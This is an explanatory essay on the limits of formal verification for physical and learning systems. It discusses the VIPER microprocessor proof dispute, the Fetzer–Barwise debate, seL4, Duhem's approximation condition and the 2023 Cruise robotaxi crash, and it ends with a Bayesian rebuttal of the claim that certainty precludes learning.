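# Can mathematical certainty be about intelligent systems?

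## What a mathematical guarantee says, and about what

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a mathematical description of a system meets a precise statement of what the system must do. Engineers have applied it to microprocessors, operating systems and software that keeps aircraft apart. Some researchers now propose applying it to advanced artificial intelligence, so that people could rely on a powerful machine in roughly the way they rely on a theorem.

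People have long disagreed about whether anyone can rely on a machine in that way. A proof gives certainty about the mathematical objects it mentions. Because machines that learn and act in the world are physical things, some philosophers and engineers conclude that a proof can never give certainty about them. Others, many of them logicians and computer scientists, think it can give a weaker form of certainty that is still worth having. Both camps use the same few concepts, which a small example can introduce.

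### A proof about a water tank

A tank holds 100 litres. A pump fills it, people draw water from it whenever they like, and a program decides once a minute whether the pump should run:

```
every minute:
    if level <= 90 then pump on
    else pump off
```

Proving anything about this program requires a formal model, a mathematical object that stands for the real system. Here the model is a number *x*, the level in litres, with these rules: the program reads *x* exactly, *x* rises by at most 10 a minute while the pump is on, *x* does not rise while the pump is off, and *x* is at most 100 at the start. A proof also requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Here the specification is that *x* never exceeds 100.

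Suppose *x* is at most 100 at the start of some minute. If *x* is 90 or less, the pump runs and adds at most 10, so *x* ends the minute at 100 or less. If *x* is above 90, the pump stays off and *x* does not rise. Either way, *x* is at most 100 when the next minute begins. Since *x* was at most 100 at the beginning, it is at most 100 after any number of minutes. This is a proof in the logician's sense, a chain of statements in which each one is either an axiom (a statement assumed without proof) or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. The axioms here are the rules for *x*.

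The proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every pattern of water use for all time, while a tester could try only a few hundred. The result is a formal guarantee, meaning a theorem that every behaviour of a formal model satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions.

A person can check a four-line program by hand, but for longer programs engineers use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access), used one to verify about 8,700 lines of C code.

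A proof assistant does not check whether the specification is sensible. A program that never switched the pump on would also satisfy the tank's specification, but it would supply no water. The seL4 developers warn, about their own work, that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may differ from what they meant or wanted.

### The "if" in every guarantee

A mathematical guarantee is a conditional statement that if the system satisfies assumptions *A*, then property *P* holds. For the tank, *A* includes the pump's top speed, the exactness of the gauge and the absence of any other inflow. Logic makes the whole conditional certain, but someone has to take measurements to find out whether a particular tank satisfies *A*. If a garden hose is also running into the tank, the theorem is still true, but the tank may overflow.

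The seL4 theorem has the same form on a much larger scale. Its conclusion is that the kernel's binary code, on two families of processor, implements the behaviour in its specification and nothing more, and that programs cannot change or read data without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. One is that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. Another is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. Engineers can gather excellent evidence for the hardware assumptions, but they cannot deduce them from the model's axioms, because the assumptions are about physical devices.

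### Einstein's remark

People who doubt that proofs apply to the physical world often quote *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture that Albert Einstein gave to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in January 1921. Einstein asked how mathematics, a product of human thought, could fit real objects so well. He answered that mathematical propositions are "not certain" to the extent that they describe reality, and that to the extent that they are certain, they do not describe it.

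He based this on the modern understanding of axioms. In the older view, everyone knows what a straight line is, and the axioms of geometry express part of that knowledge. In the modern view, "point" and "line" mean only what the axioms define them to mean. The theorems are then certain because they concern only whatever obeys the axioms. The *x* of the water tank is such an object. Treating *x* as if it were the water is a mistake the logician Jon Barwise called the Fallacy of Identification.

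In *Correctness by Construction* (2020), a post to a mailing list on system safety, the software engineer Michael Jackson used Einstein's remark to criticize the vocabulary of his own field. He argued that formal models of the equipment that software controls are necessarily imperfect, because the physical and human world is not a formal system. If "correct" implies the certainty of mathematical proof, then nobody can build a correct system of software and machinery. The engineers who verified the seL4 kernel accept this point. In *What the Proofs Assume*, they also quote Einstein, and they add that their proof does not cover the kernel if a cosmic ray randomly changes the memory.

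But Einstein also said that geometry becomes a science of real things if we add a single proposition, that solid bodies can be arranged in space in the same ways as the bodies of Euclid's geometry. He called the result "practical geometry" and counted it among the natural sciences. Because it rests on experience as well as logic, it can turn out to be false. According to relativity, measuring rods in a rotating frame of reference don't obey Euclid's rules. This discovery refuted the added proposition, which linked Euclid's theorems to the rods, but it didn't refute the theorems themselves.

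Einstein also considered the objection that no body in nature is really rigid, so theorems about rigid bodies apply to nothing. He thought this objection was much weaker than it looks, because a physicist can determine the state of a measuring rod precisely enough to use it as a rigid one.

Defenders of formal methods make a similar general claim that a formal model can approximately describe a physical system, and that its theorems then approximately hold for that system. In the discussion to which Jackson contributed, David Crocker, a maker of verification tools, had suggested that engineers include a model of the physical equipment in the specification and prove properties of the software and equipment together. He conceded that the hard part is making the model accurate and complete enough for the proofs to be meaningful. Jackson agreed about the difficulty and wanted a discipline of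 modelling devoted to it.

Accuracy alone does not close the gap, because approximately true premises do not guarantee an approximately true conclusion. In *La valeur de la connaissance approchée*, a study of how French scientists a century ago thought about approximation, Barberousse (2008) points out that this problem affects even the simplest rule of inference. The rule lets us conclude "*q*" from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*", but we cannot always conclude "approximately *q*" from "approximately *p*" and "if *p* then *q*". For example, a safe opens if all four digits are right, but it stays fully locked if three are right and the fourth is off by one.

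### Duhem's condition

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, published in French in 1906, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem worked out what would close the gap. He began with measurement, which gives an observer a "practical fact", such as a reading of 10°C. A calculation needs a "theoretical fact", which is an exact number. One practical fact corresponds to infinitely many theoretical facts. *The Principle of Stability* (Fletcher 2020) gives the example of a thermometer accurate only to 0.2 degrees, where 9.99, 10 and 10.01 all fit the same reading equally well. Better instruments narrow the range but never reduce it to a single number.

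A deduction that starts from one exact number is therefore of no use to a physicist by itself. Guillaume (2011) quotes Duhem's two-part condition in English translation in *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*. One must prove that the conclusion "remains approximately exact when the first is only approximately true", where "the first" is the premise, and one must also find the size of both errors. In the longer passage that Barberousse reproduces, the second part requires the physicist to know how far wrong the result can be given the precision of the data, and how much error the data can contain if the result is to be as accurate as he wants.

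The water tank meets the condition for some errors. Suppose the gauge is wrong by up to *g* litres and the pump delivers up to *p* litres a minute more than its makers promised. When the gauge shows 90 or less, the true level is at most 90 + *g*, and the pump adds at most 10 + *p*. When the gauge shows more than 90, the pump is off and the level does not rise. So the level never exceeds 100 + *g* + *p*. If the gauge errs by 2 litres and the pump by 1, the limit is 103. A tank that holds 105 litres can tolerate any two errors that total at most 5.

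Duhem wanted to show that some deductions can never pass, and took his example from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Hadamard's *Les surfaces à courbures opposées et leurs lignes géodésiques* (1898) is about surfaces that curve like a saddle nearly everywhere, and the paths a point follows when it slides over them without friction. Duhem asked his readers to picture the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch to infinity. Some paths on this surface close on themselves. Some wind forever around one horn, or alternate between horns and ears in complicated patterns. Others eventually run off along a horn or an ear and never come back.

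If we know the point's starting position and direction exactly, the whole path follows, including whether the point ever escapes to infinity. But a measurement gives only a small spot in which the point lies and a narrow range of directions. Suppose the true path winds around the right horn forever. Hadamard proved that any such spot and range, however small, also contain starts that lead to infinity, along any horn or ear. Finer measurements still leave such starts, but their paths make more turns around the horn before they leave. Physicists now call this kind of sensitivity chaos.

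Duhem concluded that the question would remain unanswered however precise the instruments were. Hadamard's theorem supports a slightly more exact conclusion. If a path escapes, all paths close enough to it also escape, so a fine enough measurement can in principle reveal that a point will escape, but no measurement can confirm that it will stay. This is a problem for safety because specifications of safe behaviour, including the tank's, tend to have the form "the system never leaves this region".

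Hadamard noted that over any fixed period, small enough initial errors hardly change the path, but he warned that this doesn't justify any conclusion about the path's final course. Fletcher shows the same contrast with a simpler example than the bull. Two stones fall side by side with the same acceleration, but one starts a millimetre per second faster. If nothing stops them, they are a metre apart after 1,000 seconds, and the gap eventually exceeds any given distance. A small enough difference in starting speed keeps them close for any fixed period, but no nonzero difference keeps them close for all time.

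The tank has the same weakness. Its theorem still holds with an inaccurate gauge and an overactive pump, but not with a leaky valve. Suppose the valve lets in a hundredth of a litre a minute while the pump is off. That adds 0.6 litres in an hour, and a guarantee for the next hour still holds with a small correction. In a day it adds 14.4 litres. If nobody draws any water, the tank will eventually overflow, however slow the drip, so the guarantee for all time is false, and the excess water grows without limit.

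The original four-line proof gives no hint of this. Finding it out requires further mathematics for each kind of mismatch, which is why "approximately true" has to be proved. Barberousse quotes Duhem's insistence that the mathematics of approximation is more complete and refined than exact mathematics, and sometimes much harder. She also quotes the mathematician Émile Borel on how easily people skip it. Borel observed that the longer a calculation gets, the greater the risk that its result is inexact, and the more time the person calculating has had to forget that the data were rough. Digital computers add another difficulty, because the flip of a single bit is a tiny physical event that can completely change what a program does.

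Fletcher restates Duhem's idea as a "principle of stability", under which one may infer that the real thing has some property of the model only if all sufficiently similar models have that property too. He treats this only as a necessary condition. A conclusion may hold under every small change to a model that resembles nothing in the world. Mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as "similar", because that also depends on the instruments, what people already know and what they want to find out.

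*Not Quite Killing It* (2025), a physics paper on evaporating black holes, argues that nobody is justified in drawing conclusions about real phenomena from a model unless someone can show that its results hold approximately when its idealisations (its deliberate departures from the facts) hold only approximately. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) objects to the most demanding version of such requirements, under which scientists would have to undo an idealisation completely before trusting it. It asks them instead to justify using the idealisation. Duhem's condition is compatible with this milder view, because he asked physicists only to know how much error could result from treating their numbers as exact, not to replace those numbers with truer ones.

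Anyone who hears that a machine is provably safe can therefore ask what object the theorem is about and what that object leaves out. They can also ask whether measurements, tests or a manufacturer's data sheet link the object to the machine, or whether people only hope the model is good. A third question is whether small mismatches between the two cause only small harm, and over what period. The tank's owner has good answers for the gauge and the pump, but should have the valve checked.

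## The VIPER microprocessor and the dispute over proving programs correct

In the late 1980s a British microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) went on the market with a claim that mathematicians had proved it correct. Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, had designed it for equipment whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. Nobody can test a microprocessor in every possible state, so the scientists wanted a proof that the design was right, and they kept the chip simple to make a proof feasible. It had few instructions, did not let outside devices interrupt a program, and stopped whenever it detected an error.

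The press was enthusiastic, and *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recalls in *Knowing Machines* (1996). RSRE and Charter Technologies, a small firm licensed to exploit the chip commercially, both advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a defence minister expected VIPER to be in critical military equipment from the early 1990s.

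### Four descriptions of one chip

RSRE planned the proof around four descriptions of VIPER, each more detailed than the one before:

1. The top level is a function. It takes the contents of the memory and of the registers that a programmer can see, and gives their contents after one instruction.
2. The major-state level splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching the instruction or reading from memory.
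3. The block level describes the main units of the processor, including the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which does the sums. Formulas describe what each unit does, and drawings show how the units connect.
4. The gate level lists the logic gates and the wires between them.

If each description provably implements the one above it, the gates carry out the instructions as specified. RSRE hired Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, to prove the links between the upper descriptions with a proof assistant called HOL.

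*A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, January 1987) connected the top level to the major-state level. The work took Cohn six months and over a million elementary inferences, according to *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review of the project for NASA. She found errors that an earlier proof by hand had missed. In RSRE's major-state description, for example, the processor checked for illegal instructions in the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched.

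But the proof's million inferences established less than one might expect. Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that both descriptions use the same expression for the ALU, so the proof does not depend on what the ALU does and would still hold if the ALU could not add.

The block level does deal with arithmetic, and Cohn next tried to connect it directly to the top level. First she had to turn the drawings into logic, partly by guessing from the names of the lines. She accidentally swapped two names, deduced plausible results from the faulty description, and noticed the mistake only later, when she looked the description over. After correcting it, she worked out what every instruction does to the blocks. She never proved that these effects match the top level, because resources were limited and HOL had no theory of bit strings.

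Addition shows the kind of step that was missing. At the top level, VIPER adds two 32-bit words by copying the leftmost bit of each into an extra 33rd place, adding the results, and keeping the last 32 bits of the sum. At the block level, it adds the words without the extra bit and again keeps the last 32 bits. The two methods agree because each extra bit adds either 0 or 2³² to the sum, which doesn't change the last 32 bits. A person can see this in a minute, but proving it in HOL required a chain of theorems that nobody had written. Brock and Hunt found the match much less obvious for some other instructions.

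No formal proof linked the blocks to the gates. RSRE compared the two by simulation, using more than 6,000 input patterns. Many of the inputs in a pattern were marked "don't care", so one pattern could stand for many cases. The simulation would have been as good as a proof if the patterns covered every case, but nobody proved that they did. The full ALU was too large for this method, so the engineers checked it in eight four-bit slices and argued informally that the slices worked together.

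Brock and Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER, although its makers had simulated and checked it extensively. They thought better methods could fill the gaps, and compared VIPER with the FM8502, a processor Hunt had verified in a single logic down to simple functions representing gates and registers. Engineers have since gone much further with CHERIoT-Ibex, an open-source processor design from Microsoft. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes a proof that the design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions. The University of Oxford traces the work to a third-year undergraduate's project.

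Cohn also raised an objection that further proof could not answer. Logic applies to descriptions, and neither a chip nor a designer's intention is a description. Someone can verify a formal description of a chip, but nobody can prove that the description is accurate. The errors she found in VIPER's descriptions, for example, did not show up in the chips, which were already in production when she began. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. That was lucky, but it also means that a perfect proof about her documents would not have protected the chips from a mistake in the manufacturers' documents.

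The top-level specification also omitted some of the features that mattered most for safety, such as what happens when an operator resets the processor or when the memory fails to respond in time. No proof against that specification could show that VIPER handles these events properly.

### The lawsuit

Teknis, an Australian company building a railway signalling system around VIPER, was the first commercial user to complain. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening legal action over the claims made for the chip. Windley (1990) passed the article on to HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. In the article, the Ministry of Defence called the matter one of "interpretation of the words". Charter Technologies claimed that it had not seen Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until the middle of 1989.

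In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation. It alleged that nobody had proved the design and that Charter had therefore wasted its money and staff. The ministry denied this. According to an article from *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry also required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what "proved" meant.

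Three weeks later a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense. He also said that no one had found an error in the design and that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). In *The fangs of the VIPER*, published in *Nature* that August, MacKenzie (1991) saw a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". Charter's complaint was narrower. It concerned missing mathematics, and a finished chain of proofs from the top level to the gates would have largely answered it. Several critics of program verification thought that even a finished chain would fall short, for reasons unrelated to VIPER.

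### Who reads the proofs?

The earliest of these critics were the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. In their best-known attack, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the argument, refereed it, discussed it, put it in their own words, generalised it and used it, not because someone could write out a formal proof.

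Even this process is slow and fallible. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only when a third proof supported the Americans.

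De Millo and his colleagues thought program proofs would never get this much attention, because they are long, dull and of no use to anyone working on a different program. They didn't think computers would help either. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof.

VIPER gives some support to the critics of program verification. The faulty hand proof was the kind of argument they worried about, a long one with few readers. But a proof assistant exposed the fault, without the help of many interested mathematicians. Cohn's swapped line names are better evidence for the critics. Her deductions followed from her faulty description, so HOL found nothing wrong with them, and a person had to read the description to find the mistake. People still have to read the description even when a computer checks the proof.

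### Smith on models

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith focused on that remaining task in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), which Ladkin (1996) quotes at length in *Limiting Program Verification*. One of Smith's examples was an American early-warning system that in 1960 misidentified the rising moon as a massive missile attack.

Smith's argument starts from how people build software. Designers form a model of the problem they want to solve, then write a program in terms of that model. A proof can relate the program to the model but not the model to the world, and Smith thought that "we have no theory" of that second relationship. Every model also leaves things out, because otherwise it would be useless. So a program proved correct may still not do what people intend.

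Ladkin replied that leaving things out need not introduce error. If there are five oranges in a bowl, the number five omits nearly everything about them but is exactly right about how many there are. He contrasted this with a scale model of an aeroplane, a separate object that resembles the real one only in some respects. He thought the relation between description and subject is much less mysterious than Smith suggested when a system's task is itself mathematical. He accepted Smith's doubts about a machine that gives drugs to hospital patients, because its designers would have to model how a patient's body responds.

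Much of a microprocessor's work is arithmetic, so it should be a good case for Ladkin, but someone still has to state how its operations correspond to those of arithmetic. Brock and Hunt noticed that nothing in the formal work on VIPER established that its "addition" of two 32-bit words corresponds to adding two integers. The specification defined an operation on strings of bits, and readers had to assume that it was ordinary addition.

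### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea" in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine. Barwise quotes Fetzer's summary of his argument in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians. Fetzer argued that a computer is a complex causal system, and that people can know how such a system behaves only through experience, which never gives certainty. Mathematical demonstration gives certainty, but only about abstract things. He concluded that an algorithm can be verified conclusively, but that only "inconclusive relative verifications" are possible for a program running on a machine. His argument did not depend on how carefully anyone checks a proof or chooses a model.

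Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification. In 1969 Hoare had called programming "an exact science", arguing that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal everything that will happen when it runs.

Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) responded with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and attacked the editors for printing it. Their main charge was that Fetzer had set up a straw man. They wrote that he cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about physical hardware, and that many technical papers carefully set out the limits of verification. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's position, so his target was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one. He also denied having called verification useless, saying he meant that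 nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

It is hard to say whether Hoare held the view that Fetzer attacked. His 1969 sentence refers to running a program "in any given environment", words that Barwise dropped when he quoted it. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out the omission in 1990. Barwise replied that the missing words do not settle the question, because "environment" might mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical object that represents them. Dudley also noted that Hoare, after writing in 1986 that computers are mathematical machines, added that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles.

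VIPER's advertisers are a better example of what worried Fetzer, since they did promise a proof about a chip. Researchers on both sides of the dispute respected Cohn, who had examined that promise. The ten letter-writers recommended her VIPER report as a technical reference, and Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper for its sensitivity to the issues, though he noted that she rejected his analysis.

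In a calmer letter, Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) gave up the claim to certainty but still held that verification is about real machines. They regarded it as a physical science that aims at "highly accurate predictions" of how programs will behave. A physical AND gate, which should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does not always match the logical function that describes it, but they thought the difference was too small to matter. They also thought that anyone who denied all connection between the gate and the function would have to deny that physics is possible. Fetzer had not denied all connection, since his "relative" verification allows predictions as long as they are not treated as conclusive.

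The magazine's editor then invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the argument in perspective. They thought that the verifiers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had confused what makes something true with what gives us reason to believe it. A proof gives people evidence that certain kinds of error are absent, but it doesn't cause a machine to work properly. They thought that experience could refute the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly, but nothing could prove it.

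VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, came to accept much of this. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, he agreed with Fetzer that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device, because devices wear out and break. His team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right.

### Barwise's answer

Barwise thought the verifiers had given up something important too quickly by falling back on empirical science. If no mathematical truth is about a physical object, nobody can prove anything about a running program. But engineers apply mathematics to physical objects all the time, and whatever makes that possible should work for computers too. He described two ways of applying mathematics to physical objects.

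In the axiomatic use, people state assumptions about real things and deduce consequences. Barwise's example is Euclid's geometry. He held that lines and triangles exist in the world, and that the axioms are true or nearly true of them. If the axioms are exactly true and the proof is sound, the conclusion is true. If the axioms are idealisations, Barwise held that the conclusions will be close to the facts provided that the axioms are too and the world is "continuous enough".

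In the modelling use, which Barwise considered more common, people build a model of the real thing out of mathematical objects they already understand, such as numbers or sets. The theorems are then about those objects. We can learn about the world from them to the extent that the model is faithful, by which he meant that its crucial features correspond to features of the real thing in normal circumstances. He regarded the two uses as the ends of a continuum.

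Either way, the mathematical result applies to the real system only if the model fits it, and mathematics usually can't prove that it does. Barwise did not find this alarming. People can have good evidence that a model fits, either because they built the thing and understand it or because the model has predicted well. He thought the models of computers were better than most. A theorem about such a model can't make anyone absolutely certain about a machine, but it can give them what he called "the next best thing", a justified belief that is also true.

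This is the background to his Fallacy of Identification. While mathematicians are working on a proof, it is natural and even helpful for them to treat the model as the thing itself, but it is a mistake to keep doing so after the proof is finished. Barwise thought that verifiers often made this mistake about computers. Fetzer did not make it about computers, but Barwise accused him of making it about proofs. Fetzer had taken a real proof to be a sequence of formulas in which each follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Barwise considered such a sequence only an imperfect model of a proof. Mathematicians often prove one case and observe that the others follow by symmetry. This is good reasoning, but he knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

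Barwise disagreed less with Fetzer about whole systems. A program can implement its algorithm perfectly and still be the wrong program for the job. Barwise therefore distinguished program correctness from the correctness of a computer system, which also depends on the surroundings and the people using it. Proving a system correct would require modelling what users believe about the program, what they want, and whether they can handle a mouse quickly and accurately. He wrote that modelling the computer or even the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He thought many of the bugs in finished software come from situations or uses that its designers failed to anticipate. In settings such as air traffic control, people may not survive to correct the model. Later proposals to verify AI systems that would act among people face the same difficulty.

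### Is the world continuous enough?

Barwise's proviso resembles Duhem's condition but is weaker. Duhem required a proof and known limits on the errors. Barwise only supposed that axioms close to the truth would give conclusions close to the truth if conditions in the world were favorable, and he did not explain how to tell whether they were.

A smooth world does not guarantee that conclusions survive small errors. On Hadamard's surfaces, which are perfectly smooth, predictions for a fixed period survive small errors, but the prediction that a point will never escape does not. Whether a conclusion survives depends on the conclusion as well as on the world, so someone has to check each theorem separately.

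Computers are unusual because, at the electrical level, they do better than Barwise required. A logic gate treats any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another range as 1. If noise moves a signal within its range, the output doesn't change. Manufacturers publish these ranges, so engineers know how much error the premise can contain without causing any error in the conclusion. This is the best argument for Bevier, Smith and Young's view that the gap between a gate and its logical function is harmless in practice.

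Small mistakes in the logic, by contrast, can cause large errors. Suppose that one of the 32 output wires of an adder always carries a 0 and the rest work perfectly. Depending on which wire it is, a wrong answer is off by as little as 1 or as much as 2,147,483,648. Cohn's swapped names were also about as small a slip as a description can contain, but that didn't limit the harm they could do. An engineer therefore learns very little from knowing that a description of a circuit is almost right, which is a good reason to want a machine-checked proof for that part of the work.

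Neither pattern fits users and surroundings very well. Duhem's condition works for errors that have a size, such as two litres on a gauge. If the designers of a warning system forget to include the moon in their model, the omission has no size, and no calculation from the model will reveal it.

### Testing a verified kernel

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, returned to the dispute in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He agrees that theorems are about mathematical entities and that a model which has always worked could still fail tomorrow. He points out that computer scientists also rely on assumptions that everyone knows to be false, such as that the hardware never fails or that nobody can break an encryption scheme. Each of these assumptions needs attention, though not necessarily a proof.

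Since Paulson grants so much, he disagrees with Fetzer mostly about what follows. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing because they had a proof. He much prefers Cohn's paper, which criticized specific exaggerated claims. He is less fair when he presents Fetzer as arguing that verification is pointless, a conclusion Fetzer had disowned in 1989.

To find out what testing a verified system still needs, Paulson asked Gerwin Klein about seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Its developers test the code that the proofs assume to be correct and the configurations that no proof covers. They also run the kernel with the libraries and frameworks that people use with it. They test the verified code too. Some of these tests measure speed and other timing properties, and others check that the kernel's interface to other programs is the one its developers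 intended, which Cohn had argued no proof can establish.

Paulson reports that testers of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof, found bugs in its unverified parts, and he takes the evidence so far to suggest that bugs do not turn up in verified code. He doubts that testing alone could ever achieve the same result. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. A computer system, he writes, is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

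## Self-driving cars and the argument that certainty rules out learning

Unlike a microprocessor, which works inside a sealed package, a driverless car has to cope with whatever happens in the street. In San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

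Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi's computer had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and its forecasts of their paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not check whether two other road users might collide, and it lost track of her soon after they did. When the taxi ran into her head-on, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its designers had programmed it to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote operators in Arizona could intervene.

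The investigators found no failure of hardware or software, so the accident came from what the design left out. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagreed in a shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), writing that it is quite foreseeable that one car could throw a pedestrian into the next lane.

### Lee's case against certainty

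Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has used this accident to argue that engineers want both proof that a car will always behave safely and a car that adapts to situations nobody foresaw, but cannot have both. He put it most bluntly in *Certainty or Intelligence* (2024), a talk subtitled "Pick One!". In the abstract of a conference keynote on the same subject, he suggested more cautiously that the two "may be fundamentally incompatible".

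Part of his case rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation. Let *S* be a statement such as "the car will stay in its lane", and let *O* be something we observe. Writing P(*S*|*O*) for the probability of *S* given *O*, the rule is:

```
P(S|O) = P(O|S) × P(S) / P(O)
```

If P(*S*) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever we observe. If P(*S*) is 1, then P(*O*|*S*) equals P(*O*), so they cancel and the answer is 1. Suppose engineers had proved that nobody could fit under the taxi, and had set the probability of a person being there to 0. No evidence from the bumps, the spinning wheel or the camera could then have raised it. Lee concludes that certainty makes learning impossible. Like the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, he thinks intelligence requires adapting to many environments, so certainty makes intelligence impossible too.

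Lee's case also rests on his view that prediction is the foundation of intelligence, rather than logic and calculation, as many engineers suppose. He thinks evolution produced logic and mathematics because they help animals predict. His main evidence is the language models of 2022 and 2023, such as GPT-4, which learned algebra while learning to predict text. They did not use the flawless arithmetic of the computers they ran on, and GPT-4's mistakes reminded him of a graduate student's. He infers that nobody will usefully explain such machines as chains of deductions, even though every step is a calculation.

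Even if Lee is right about the origins of logic, that has little bearing on guarantees. The proof about the water tank holds whether logic is a foundation of thought or a late invention. His view does give a reason to doubt that anyone will prove much about the insides of a large neural network, which he also doubts because of its size. But engineers can sometimes put a simple barrier around a machine they can't explain, and prove that the barrier works.

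Lee's distinction between two kinds of model is more useful for judging a guarantee. Scientists change a model that doesn't fit the world, whereas engineers often require the world to fit the model. If a chip doesn't do what its logic diagram shows, the manufacturer throws away the chip. Lee adapts the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful, writing that for engineers "all physical systems are wrong, but some are useful". A program is normally a model of the engineering kind, and factories have become very good at building electronics that fit. A model of a San Francisco street has to be of the scientific kind, because Cruise could not make the pedestrians fit it.

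### A certain theorem and an uncertain model

The argument from Bayes' rule is mathematically correct, but its premise that a proof of safety sets P(*S*) to 1 is false. The proof establishes only that P(*S*|*M*) = 1, where *M* stands for "the formal model fits the real system". Observations can change the probability of *M*.

Suppose engineers have a theorem of this kind and are 99% confident in the model. They think the system has a 50% chance of being safe even if the model is wrong. Their overall probability of safety is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

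Now a sensor reports an anomaly that has a probability of 0.001 if the model fits and 0.2 if it does not. We assume that the anomaly gives no other evidence about whether the system is safe. The total probability of seeing it is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299. Of this, 0.00099 comes from the case where the model fits, so P(*M*) falls to 0.00099 / 0.00299, or about 0.33. The probability of safety falls to 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.67. After a second, independent anomaly, we would have almost no confidence in the model.

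| | At the start | After one anomaly | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model fits, P(*M*) | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Probability of safety, P(*S*) | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Probability of safety if the model fits, P(*S*\|*M*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The engineers have learned a great deal, and the theorem is still just as certain. Certainty about one statement rules out learning about that statement and its logical consequences, but people can still learn about everything else.

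Part of Lee's argument still holds. Anyone who sets P(*M*) itself to 1 can't learn from anomalies, and designers can build the same mistake into a machine. Cruise's software came close to having this flaw. It had no way of representing a collision between the Nissan and the woman, so no evidence could make it treat that collision as likely.

The figures for what happens when the model is wrong are also guesses, since the engineers can't derive them from a theorem about the model. Without them, the engineers can conclude only that the system is at least as likely to be safe as the model is to fit. After one anomaly, that lower bound on the probability of safety is only 0.33.

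Lee's strongest point is that a system that keeps learning keeps changing, so a proof about the software a car ran last month may not apply to the software it runs today.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), by the risk researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, makes a similar correction to scientific estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of disaster would be one in a thousand if it were, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw. A report that calls the disaster impossible needs the same correction.

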